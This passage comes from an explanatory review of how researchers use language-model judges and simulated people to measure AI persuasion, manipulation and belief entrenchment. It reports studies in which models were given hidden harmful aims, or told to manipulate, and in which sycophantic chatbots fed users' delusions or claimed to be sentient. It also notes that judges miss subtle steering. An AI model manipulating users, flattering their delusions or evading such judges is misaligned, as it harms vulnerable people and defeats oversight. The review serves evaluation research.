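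The choice of traits made a large difference. In the survey, the TVD of several models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3, rose at first, as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status. It fell once they added religion, and kept falling as they added questions chosen for the topic, such as which cable news network the person watches.

A more detailed persona can make the groups less alike. Lin and colleagues compare this to a known problem in statistics, in which adjusting for only some of the differences between groups can increase the bias. This can happen when two differences offset each other. Suppose that a message leads the model to simulate more rural readers, which adds 6 points to the share of Republicans, and more readers with postgraduate degrees, which subtracts 5. The share of Republicans then differs by only 1 point between the conditions. If the persona states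 the person's education, the second difference disappears and the gap grows to 6 points. The experiments don't show whether this happened, but they do show that a longer list of demographic details may not prevent drift. Many persuasion tests use such a list to describe their simulated targets.

Choosing traits close to the topic carries a risk similar to the problem with consistency training. One of the added questions was whether the US borders are currently secure, and the simulated people answered it after reading a statement about border security. In real people, such a statement might raise the priority of immigration by making them feel that the borders are insecure. A persona that states the answer in advance prevents that shift, so the message looks weaker than it would be with people. When the measured effect changes as traits are added, some of the change may be real persuasion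 that the added traits have removed. Researchers could reduce this risk by asking for the extra traits before the simulated person sees either message.

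## How reliable are LLM judges in place of human judges?

In many tests, another LLM scores the simulated conversation. These LLM judges do three different jobs. Some rate how persuasive or manipulative a text is, some predict how far a particular person's belief moved, and some play a listener with an assigned background who hears arguments and decides who is right. A judge that is good at one of these jobs can be poor at the others. For example, it might identify every manipulative tactic in a conversation but fail to predict whether any of them changed the person's belief.

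### Does manipulative language predict belief change?

Shen and colleagues could test this because they had measured how far each of 1,035 participants' beliefs moved in an experiment on everyday advice, in which GPT-4o often had a hidden aim. They call the resulting resource PUPPET. They took prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation, deception and persuasion, ran them all on GPT-4o, and compared the scores with the size of each person's belief shift, regardless of direction.

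| What the judge rates | Scale | Correlation with size of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness | 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| Any unethical persuasion strategy | Yes or no | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 1 to 5 | 0.004 |
| Authenticity | 1 to 5 | −0.049 |
| Fairness | 1 to 5 | 0.018 |
| Deception (AI-LieDar) | −1, 0 or 1 | 0.007 |
| Manipulation (CLAIM, made for courtrooms) | Yes or no | 0.039 |
| Manipulation (MentalManip, made from film dialogue) | Yes or no | −0.022 |

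Only the rating of overall persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation with how much people changed their views, and it accounts for about 2% of the variation in that change (0.137² ≈ 0.02). That rating comes from *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, whose judge gives higher scores mainly for good arguing.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors because it counts a 20-point move away from the assistant's aim the same as a 20-point move towards it, and some people would have moved without any manipulation. Even a perfect detector of manipulation could therefore have a low correlation with how far people moved. GPT-4o had also conducted the conversations it was judging, so another model might have done better with the same prompts. Still, participants whose assistant had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief, and the detectors'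 scores were almost no help in identifying who moved far.

Google DeepMind found a similar mismatch in nine experiments with 10,101 people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had participants in the US, the UK and India discuss public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. The researchers point out that if the link had been strong, developers could have estimated a model's impact before release by counting the cues.

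Counting cues can still show whether a model *tries* to manipulate, which is what the APE test measures, but even there an LLM judge may underestimate differences. Shen and colleagues had two people rate how strongly the assistant pursued a hidden aim in 17 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.5 for assistants with a hidden aim and 1.4 for those without. An LLM judge given the same instructions averaged 2.2 and 1.2, a gap of 1 point instead of about 3. The sample is tiny, but a judge like this would make a manipulative assistant look nearly harmless.

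### Predicting the belief shift directly

Shen and colleagues then gave four models the conversation, the belief statement and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The table shows the results. The root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large misses, and a positive bias means the model's predictions were too high on average. I calculated the last row from the average and spread of the real shifts.

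| Predictor | Correlation with real shift | Root-mean-square error | Average miss | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | 15.6 | −0.1 |
| "No change" for everyone | – | about 22.6 | 15.7 | about −3.3 |

The correlations are far better than the detectors', but the errors are nearly as large as the standard deviation of the shifts, which was about 22 points. Only GPT-4o had a clearly smaller average error than the rule that nobody changes their mind, which needs no language model. That rule is hard to beat because the typical participant's opinion hardly changed.

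The prediction therefore has little practical value for an individual. If GPT-4o predicts a shift of +10, the real shift could plausibly be anywhere from about −30 to +50. Some of the correlation may also have nothing to do with the conversation, because the first rating alone gives some indication of the direction of the shift. Someone who starts at 95, for example, can't rise much.

Averaging over a group largely cancels random errors but leaves the bias. The bias is small on a 100-point scale, but the real average shift was only about 3 points. Llama's predictions would give an average of about 6, nearly double the true figure, and GPT-4o's would give about 2. DeepSeek's average was almost exactly right, although its predictions for individuals had the lowest correlation of the four.

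A constant bias would cancel out in a comparison of two assistants, but Llama overestimated shifts more when the assistant had a harmful aim. For the other three models, Shen and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the six conditions. But they compared only the size of the errors, not their direction, which is a weak test for differences in bias. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, a bias of 3 points in one condition raises the average size of the errors there by only about 0.2 points. The test could easily miss a bias that large, which could be as big as the average effect.

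The correlations also varied with the condition. GPT-4o did best (0.54) when the assistant had a harmful aim and a profile of the participant. All four models did worst (0.18 to 0.34) when the assistant had a profile and a benign aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt manipulation makes belief shifts easier to predict.

Telling the models about the participant's demographics, personality, moral values, life goals and attitudes to AI didn't help much. GPT-4o's correlation went from 0.460 to 0.453, Llama's from 0.436 to 0.430 and Gemini's from 0.409 to 0.410. Only DeepSeek's improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. Such details had not reliably helped in Pohl and colleagues' simulations either.

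All these results come from conversations with real people, whose replies often hint at whether they are being persuaded. In a fully simulated test, the judge reads a simulated target's replies instead. If the target gives in too easily, even an excellent judge will report a belief shift that no real person would have shown.

### How well could any judge do?

In 2024, Anthropic measured on a seven-point scale how far arguments shifted the views of 3,832 readers, with three readers for each argument. It also tried using models in place of the readers, but found that their scores "did not correlate well" with human judgments, though it gave no figure. It suggested three possible reasons: models may favour their own arguments, agree with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding that the task requires.

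A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, offers a less damning explanation, which is that even another person's reaction is a weak predictor of how someone will respond. In Anthropic's published data, it found 795 pairs of readers who had the same argument and the same first rating. One reader's shift explained only 4.2% of the variation in the other's, a correlation of about 0.2. Three GPT models came close to that level, though they all predicted too much persuasion. The models predicted the exact shift for 43% to 53% of readers, while a second human reader matched the first in 52% of pairs. Always answering "no change" would have been right 65% of the time.

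We can use the human correlation to estimate the best result a judge could achieve from the argument alone. Suppose that each reader's shift is the argument's average effect plus a personal part that is unrelated between readers. The correlation between two readers, ρ, is then the share of the variation that comes from the argument. A judge that knew every argument's true average effect would correlate with a single reader at

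√ρ = √0.205 ≈ 0.45

and with the average of three readers at

√(3ρ / (1 + 2ρ)) ≈ 0.66

So even a perfect judge would get only a mediocre score when compared with Anthropic's three readers per argument. Without knowing how low the automated correlation was, we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from the judges' errors. Rescala and colleagues found that models recognise convincing arguments about as well as people do, which also suggests that human judges wouldn't have scored very highly. The limit of 0.45 doesn't apply to PUPPET, because a judge that reads the participant's own replies also has some information about the personal part.

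### Judges with an assigned background

In research on AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The aim is to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Some studies give human judges and persona-prompted models the same task, so they can be used to check simulated listeners against human ones.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, first on their own and then after three rounds of debate between two copies of GPT-4o. In a comparison called *consultancy*, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. GPT-4o then judged the same claims using personas that copied the participants' demographics and their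 beliefs about masks, vaccines and the origin of the virus.

After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time without a persona and 77.3% with one, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the persona. Rahman and colleagues see the higher accuracy as promising for supervising AI. It is a fault for simulating people, because a model playing a sceptical layperson should not become better than the layperson at spotting false claims.

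The models and the people gave the same verdict in 66.1% of debates with personas and 67.9% without them. Both figures are significantly above 50%, but that is a low bar, because two judges who are usually right will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. With accuracies of 77% and 70%, they would agree on

0.77 × 0.70 + 0.23 × 0.30 ≈ 61%

of the claims. Without a persona, when both are right about 70% of the time, the figure is 58%. If the models' accuracy was the same in the repeated debates, the verdicts matched about 5 points more often than this with a persona and about 10 points more often without one. The persona seems to have made GPT-4o more accurate but no more like the person it was playing. In consultancy, personas did help, and agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7%.

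Agreement on the final verdict doesn't show that the models changed their minds as people did. The study's main results include belief changes only for the human judges, whose accuracy rose by about 7 points after a debate in both the mainstream and the sceptical group.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured human and model judges before and after a debate. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well and wrote a true and a false general belief about each. About half of the human judges held the false belief. The model judges received either the true or the false belief in their instructions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question on the topic.

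| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 60.1% | +9.9 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 60.9% | +7.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 53.8% | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% | 52.5% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% | 50.8% | −1.5 |

The changes for people, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were statistically significant. The 507 human participants were split across five conditions, so the estimate of the human gain is imprecise, and the true gain may not be larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But a researcher who used Claude Sonnet 4 as a stand-in would have concluded that debate has no effect.

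Claude's average also combines two very different groups. It was right 91% of the time before the debate and 93% after when its instructions gave it a true belief, but 13% before and 8% after when they gave it a false one. With a false belief, GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. Debate moved people towards the truth on average, but it moved two of the models further towards the false beliefs they had been assigned. A single advocate had the opposite effect on Claude, lowering its accuracy from 92% to 75% with a true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with a false one.

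These changes may not be changes of belief. Unlike human sceptics, the models were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may process these instructions as contradictory, and that some of the results may reflect how the models resolve the conflict.

The strength of the assigned belief may also explain why the persona judges did so much better in the COVID-19 study. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models in that study could still use what they knew, whereas the prompts in their own study largely overrode that knowledge. When they assigned no belief, Claude was right 85% of the time before hearing any arguments. Researchers can probably adjust the prompt to make a simulated listener as accurate as the average person, but that wouldn't make it respond to arguments as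 people do.

### How judge error distorts a comparison

Many tests ask the judge a yes-or-no question, such as whether the assistant manipulated the user, and compare the share of "yes" answers for two assistants. Two error rates determine what happens to the result. *Recall* is the share of manipulative conversations that the judge flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. If the true rate of manipulation is θ, recall is r and the false alarm rate is f, the judge reports

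p = rθ + f(1 − θ) = (r − f)θ + f

This is a standard formula for imperfect tests, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to LLM judges. Take a judge with 45% recall and 5% false alarms. One assistant manipulates in 30% of its conversations and another in 15%:

0.45 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.17

0.45 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.11

The true gap of 15 points appears as 6 because the judge's errors multiply every gap by r − f, which is 0.40 here. Statisticians call this Youden's J. The order of the assistants is still correct, but a researcher would need about four times as many conversations to detect the difference reliably.

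The same judge overstates how often rare behaviour occurs. It would report manipulation in 5% of conversations with an assistant that never manipulates. With these error rates, the reported figure is too high when the true rate is below about 8% and too low when it is above.

Recall may be even lower than 45% for long conversations. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge checked conversations between customers and AI agents carrying out transactions, and found only about 20% of the defects. It found none in one set of conversations, so the true defect rate there could not be estimated from its results. With 20% recall and 5% false alarms, the 15-point gap would shrink to about 2 points.

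So far, the judge's error rates have been the same for both assistants. But a judge may notice open pressure more easily than subtle steering. In the invented cases below, the false alarm rate is always 5%, but recall can differ between assistants A and B.

| | True rate, A / B | Recall, A / B | Reported rate, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recall | 30% / 15% | 45% / 45% | 17% / 11% |
| A pushes openly, B steers subtly | 20% / 20% | 70% / 30% | 18% / 10% |
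| A pushes openly, B steers subtly | 20% / 30% | 70% / 30% | 18% / 12.5% |

In the second row, the judge reports a difference that doesn't exist. In the third, it ranks the more manipulative assistant as safer. The choice of judge can also change the sign of a result, as it did for the stance gap in Huang's study.

Researchers can estimate a judge's error rates from a sample of conversations labelled by humans and then correct the reported figures, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. But *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the corrected figures will also be wrong if the error rates vary with the type of content and the labelled sample has a different mix of types from the full set. In the table's last two cases, correcting both assistants' figures with their average recall would leave the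 false ranking in place.

### When models share their errors

A judge can also miss the simulator's mistakes when both are the same model or come from the same family, because it may share them. Suppose that a model family overrates arguments with long lists of statistics. The simulated target gives in to such an argument, and the judge wrongly accepts this as what a real person would do. The APE test, for example, uses GPT-4o for both roles, playing the user and grading the replies.

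The closest evidence comes from tests with right and wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself. The study did not simulate people, but a judge could similarly approve an unrealistic reaction if it shares the simulating model's mistake.

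Adding a judge from another company may not help much, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each matched the labels 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40).

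Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges based on five smaller, openly available models had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models together are worth only 1.4. These numbers measure how much independent evidence a panel provides, so a panel with a lower number isn't necessarily less accurate.

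High agreement between models can therefore be misleading. If two models each match people's yes-or-no verdicts in 70% of cases and their errors are independent, they agree with each other in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). If they make exactly the same errors, they agree in 100% of cases but still differ from people in 30%. Researchers who checked only the agreement between models would have more confidence in the identical pair, even though its second model adds no information.

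On ChangeMyView, eight models agreed with one another more than with the people they were simulating. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a different type of automated grader and found that they also agreed with each other more than with human labels. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of the other grader's confident errors. Shared training, unstated conventions among the human raters, and disagreement between those raters are all possible causes, and the study can't separate them.

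Adding judges helps only if they make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors were barely correlated with those of smaller models (0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok did better, at 93.3%, because the small models were much less accurate. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, majority votes among people were correct 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Majority votes among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs improved only from 51% to 54%, and seven copies did not do significantly better.

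## Can simulated people show whether an AI entrenches beliefs?

A persuader tries to move everyone the same way, so the average change in belief shows how well the persuasion worked. Entrenchment moves people further toward the view they already hold, so the average can miss it. If a chatbot makes both supporters and opponents of a car-free city centre surer of their views, the supporters' ratings go up, the opponents' go down, and the average may not change. Counting how many people switch sides would also miss the effect, because everyone stays on their original side.

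A single shift in belief is also ambiguous, because someone who goes from 70 to 76 after a conversation may have become entrenched or may have heard a good argument. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats entrenchment as a pattern across many beliefs. The paper distinguishes it from confirmation bias, which concerns how a person seeks and interprets particular pieces of evidence and which psychologists find hard to measure reliably.

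### The Martingale Score

Their test relies on a property of rational belief. Suppose that someone thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true and is about to look for a piece of evidence. They would find it 80% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. The chance of finding it is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

If they find it, Bayes' rule raises their belief to 0.56 / 0.68, or about 82%. If they don't, it lowers their belief to 0.14 / 0.32, or about 44%. A rise is more likely, but a fall would be larger, so the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 70%. If the person could foresee an average rise, they would already have a reason to hold the higher belief now.

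Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. For a belief b and its next shift Δb, the property is

E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p

so the current belief shouldn't predict the average size or direction of the next shift. The Martingale Score, M, is the slope of a straight line fitted to the shifts:

Δb = β₀ + M × b + error

Here is an invented result for four people:

| Belief before | Belief shift |
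|---|---|
| 20 | −4 |
| 40 | −1 |
| 60 | +1 |
| 80 | +4 |

The average starting belief is 50 and the average shift is 0, so the slope is

M = [(−30)(−4) + (−10)(−1) + (10)(1) + (30)(4)] / [30² + 10² + 10² + 30²] = 260 / 2,000 = 0.13

A positive score means entrenchment, and proper updating would give a score of zero. A negative score means that high ratings fell relative to low ones.

A slope of 0.13 has a barely noticeable effect in one conversation but a large one over many. On the fitted line, a person who starts at 60 moves to 61.3. If the same slope applied in every later conversation, their distance from the midpoint would grow by 13% each time, and after ten conversations they would be at about 84.

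The slope doesn't depend on the average shift. If the chatbot had also argued for the claim and moved everyone up by 5 points, the shifts would be +1, +4, +6 and +9. The score would still be 0.13, even though the two opponents would have moved towards the claim. A positive score therefore indicates entrenchment only if the average shift is near zero or the AI argues each side equally often.

He and colleagues developed the score for the reasoning of language models and leave applying it to people for future work. They ran six models on forecasting questions, opinions from ChangeMyView and decisions about whether to accept a research paper. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and gave a probability after every step. Of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step, 51 had a positive score. The average score was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for research papers and 0.10 for ChangeMyView.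 All three negative scores came from decisions about research papers in which the prompt told the model to argue only for its existing view. That instruction ought to produce the most entrenchment, so the score doesn't always work as intended.

The judge was also told to give its own assessment as an outside observer, so the score may partly measure how convincing the judge found the reasoning rather than how confident the model was. Two human raters' probabilities correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, but each rated only about 20 problems.

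A positive score can also arise without entrenchment. Suppose that claims people rate at 60 turn out to be true 75% of the time, and claims they rate at 40 only 25% of the time. These people are too cautious, so accurate information would push their ratings apart and produce a positive slope. For the forecasting models, at least, the score does seem to reflect a fault, because set-ups with scores further from zero made less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for research papers.

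### Why people can look less entrenched than simulators

Human ratings contain random error. Someone whose settled view is 70 may choose 76 one day and 66 the next. People whose first rating happens to be above their settled view will tend to give a lower one the second time, and those who start below it will tend to give a higher one. This *regression to the mean* looks like the opposite of entrenchment.

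The *reliability* of a rating, r, is the share of its variation that reflects real differences in belief. Any error in the first rating enters the calculation twice, because it raises the starting belief and lowers the shift by the same amount. If the errors in the two ratings are unrelated, the observed slope is

r × M − (1 − r)

With a true slope of 0.13 and a reliability of 0.85, this gives

0.85 × 0.13 − 0.15 ≈ −0.04

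A researcher would conclude that these people had become slightly more moderate, although they had become more entrenched. Suppose simulated people have the same true slope but answer more consistently, with a reliability of 0.98. Their observed slope is 0.98 × 0.13 − 0.02, or about +0.11. Only the simulated people would appear to become entrenched, although both groups responded to the chatbot in the same way.

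A control group solves most of this problem. If people talk about dogs and cats and their beliefs about traffic don't really change, their observed slope is −0.15. Subtracting that from −0.04 leaves 0.11, which is the true slope multiplied by the reliability. Researchers can also ask for two ratings before the conversation and use one as the starting belief and the other to calculate the shift, so the same error doesn't affect both.

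Simulators need the same correction because they aren't always consistent. When Bozdag and colleagues asked language models the same opening question more than once, the answers varied noticeably. Simulators can also have errors of their own that affect the slope. The simulated participants in Pohl and colleagues' experiment mostly avoided the ends of the scale, which would hide entrenchment among people who start with strong views.

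Simulated people are especially tempting for this question because an adequate experiment with real people would be large. Researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.11 between two slopes. This assumes that shifts have a standard deviation of 22 points, as they did in Shen and colleagues' experiment on everyday advice, and that starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points.

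### Real people after one message from an AI

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured changes in the strength of belief as well as changes of side. Their 304 American participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, with no option to choose exactly 50. After each rating they read one message from an AI and rated the statement again. The researchers sorted the responses into five types:

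| Type | What happened | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | The AI disagreed and the person changed sides | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement | The AI agreed and the person became surer | 28.7% |
| Weakening | The AI disagreed and the person became less sure | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | The rating stayed the same | 22.1% |
| Deviation | The person moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

Reinforcement was the most common response, and a test that only counts changes of side would miss it. Such a test would also underestimate the effect of a confident tone. Highly confident messages moved ratings an average of 13.2 points towards the AI's position, compared with 10.6 for hesitant ones, but didn't cause significantly more changes of side.

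Reinforcement alone isn't entrenchment, though. The AI agreed with the participant in about 57% of trials, and participants became surer in roughly half of those. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer or became less sure about 70% of the time. People who move with the AI in both cases are responding to what they read, and on the factual claims they were right to do so, because the AI's answers were always correct. Entrenchment becomes a danger if an assistant agrees with nearly everyone, because its users would have their beliefs reinforced but rarely see the messages that change people's minds.

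Entrenchment would be easier to see if people became surer after the AI *disagreed* with them. Wu and colleagues count these cases as deviations, but they also count people who became less sure after the AI agreed, so the deviation rate doesn't show how often disagreement made people surer. Many deviations were misunderstandings of the AI's position. When the researchers used the position participants thought the AI had taken, the share of deviations fell from 19.3% to 12.2%.

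No group rated the statements twice without reading a message, so we can't tell how much of the reinforcement came from the AI. Participants also saw their first rating marked on the scale when they gave the second one. This probably reduced random error, but it may have discouraged them from changing their ratings.

### Simulating a loop between users and an AI

An experiment with one message per statement can't show what happens when an AI keeps reacting to what a user believes. Simulations can explore this, some without a language model. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical user who starts undecided between a true and a false hypothesis and updates by Bayes' rule. In each of 100 rounds, the user's message affects the chatbot's reply, which then affects the user's belief. The study counts a simulation as a catastrophic spiral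 if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis.

With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. When the chatbot was strongly sycophantic and the simulated users didn't know it, some quickly became confident of the truth and others of the falsehood. These users had no bias of their own, but they treated the chatbot's replies as fair evidence when it was choosing replies to please them. Entrenchment in real people could therefore come from the AI's selection of evidence, the way people interpret it, or both, and a Martingale Score couldn't separate these causes.

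Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, examine a loop that involves many users. An AI learns what its users believe and repeats it to them, and they take it for independent confirmation. In their mathematical model, the AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. With N − 1 users, the group settles on a false belief if

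(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights set to 0.11, the product is 1.21, so the confidence that users get from the echo of their own beliefs grows by 21% on each round trip through the AI. New observations add only a constant amount of confidence each time, so the echo soon outweighs them and preserves whatever errors it contains. With weights of 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the echo fades. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so having millions of users does not necessarily push the product above 1.

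They then replaced the equations with language models. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people, with opinions taken from ChangeMyView, and an authority they consulted. In each round, the authority summarized everyone's opinions, and the simulated people revised their views according to a preassigned level of trust. GPT-4.1 scored each opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire from the US Supreme Court would spoil her legacy, opinions started in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and ended at around 0.9.

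Many simulated people changed sides on the way, so this differs from the entrenchment that He and colleagues measure. If everyone ends at 0.9, someone who started at 0.2 has moved up by 0.7 and someone who started at 0.8 by only 0.1. The Martingale Score over the whole run would be strongly negative, about −1. *Lock-in* means that a group loses its variety of opinion and can't easily recover it, which can happen even if individuals change their minds a great deal.

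The simulation shows where such a loop could lead, but the researchers built the loop in by having the authority learn from the group and the group trust the authority. They also left out new evidence from the outside world, the main thing that could break a false consensus, and they say later simulations should add it. The movement to the extremes is more interesting because a summary of two camps could equally have settled in the middle. But one model played every part, and Ko and Geiping found that pairs of identical models often drift to a position of their own. A version in which the authority can't see the group's opinions would help separate that drift from the effect of the loop.

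### Users who follow a script

Some tests make the simulated user stubborn from the start. In *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 390 ten-turn histories of users with a mistaken belief. Under the prompt for these histories, titled "User Simulator (Tunnel Vision & Confirmation Bias)", a user whose attempt fails must not immediately give up the belief but should assume that they need to try harder. In one history, a cook tries to make hot pot broth by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water. The paste is meant for a dipping sauce and won't dissolve, so the cook turns up the heat and keeps stirring.

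The tested model reads some or all of the history, infers what the user believes and proposes a solution. Nobody replies to the solution, so the test can't show whether the user's belief changes. It doesn't need to, because its purpose is to find out whether an assistant notices a mistaken premise. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions improved by an average of 13 points out of 100 when the researchers told it to work out the user's belief and background first.

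Mistaken premises are common among real users. Ruan and colleagues had software experts read 100 long conversations between people and coding agents, and 47 of them began with an incomplete or incorrect instruction. The agent noticed the problem and acted on it in only nine of the 47. These figures don't show how firmly the users held on to their mistakes. The scripted users hold on to theirs because the prompt requires it, so the test assumes their persistence rather than measuring it.

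The same applies to tests with a simulated vulnerable user. In Spiral-Bench, created by AI researcher Sam Paech, the tested model has 30 conversations of 20 turns each with Kimi-K2, another language model. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, Kimi-K2 plays a "seeker" who trusts quickly and is easy to influence. Depending on the scenario, the seeker might pursue a conspiracy theory or develop wild ideas. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) adds that the character eventually rants about delusional beliefs. A judge then grades the tested model's replies.

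*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses a more fixed format. Each of its sixteen 12-turn scenarios follows a delusion as it develops, such as the user's belief that they have a divine mission. A judge model scored how far eight models confirmed the delusion, helped the user do something harmful, or tried to intervene. All eight tended to go along with the delusions rather than challenge them.

These tests can reveal dangerous replies, and people can check the grades. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kimi-K2 played the user in 56 conversations with two versions of ChatGPT, and two people and GPT-5 graded all 1,120 turns. They graded only the chatbot's behaviour, such as flattery, reinforcement of delusions, pushback and suggestions to seek help. One grader observed that GPT-5 consistently challenged the user's false claims, but often after a short remark that seemed to validate them. The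 grades can't show whether a real user would remember the remark or the correction.

The choice of character also affects which chatbots look safe. Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but well with the personas in *AI Induced Psychosis*, which concludes that the model is susceptible to one type of character and not the other. Replies can also change as a scripted conversation goes on. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) asked models in Spiral-Bench conversations what they assumed about the user. All of them increasingly assumed that the user was looking for emotional support, company and a sense of belonging, which might help explain why their replies become more accommodating.

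To learn about the user's beliefs, researchers would have to compare assistants. If a simulated user with a script like the seeker's goes from 80 to 90 with both a flattering assistant and a careful one, the 10-point rise comes from the script. If the user goes to 90 with the flattering assistant but only to 82 with the careful one, the difference might come from the assistants, provided that the simulated user reacts to agreement and challenge as people do. Researchers can't rely on that with GPT-6 Luna, which often disputed errors that most real users let pass, or with a simulator trained to keep its persona.

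*DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals while using chatbots, rather than an invented character. Its judge checks conversations of realistic length for behaviour linked to delusions. Real messages make the test of the chatbot more realistic, but each person was writing to the chatbot they had at the time, so the transcripts can't show what they would have written if the chatbot had contradicted them.

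### Real people over many conversations

The most direct evidence on long-term use comes from people who say it harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 such users, many of whom belonged to a support group. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. According to the study, such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may reach these topics more often.

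These logs show that chatbots do produce such replies with vulnerable people, which is a reason to test for them. The logs can't show how often chatbots entrench delusions, because the study selected users who had reported harm. They also don't show how these users' beliefs would have developed without a chatbot.

Qiu and colleagues looked for a broader effect in WildChat, using a year of data on about 167,000 users. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, especially concepts about morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the 1% most active users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline linked to the updates, but only two were statistically significant.

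The researchers describe this as early evidence. The data contain no ratings of belief, and people may write about fewer subjects because they have learned what a chatbot is good for. A better test would randomly assign people to assistants that differ in how readily they agree with the user, and measure the same beliefs over weeks or months. Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers outside AI companies could do this with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies before the user sees them.

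## How can a simulator be checked against real people?

Researchers often judge a simulator by how closely its answers resemble those of real people. This check is popular partly because it requires no experiment, only a survey of people who read no message. But a persuasion test measures a difference between conditions, and a simulator can give fairly realistic answers in every condition and still get that difference wrong.

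### Realistic answers and accurate effects

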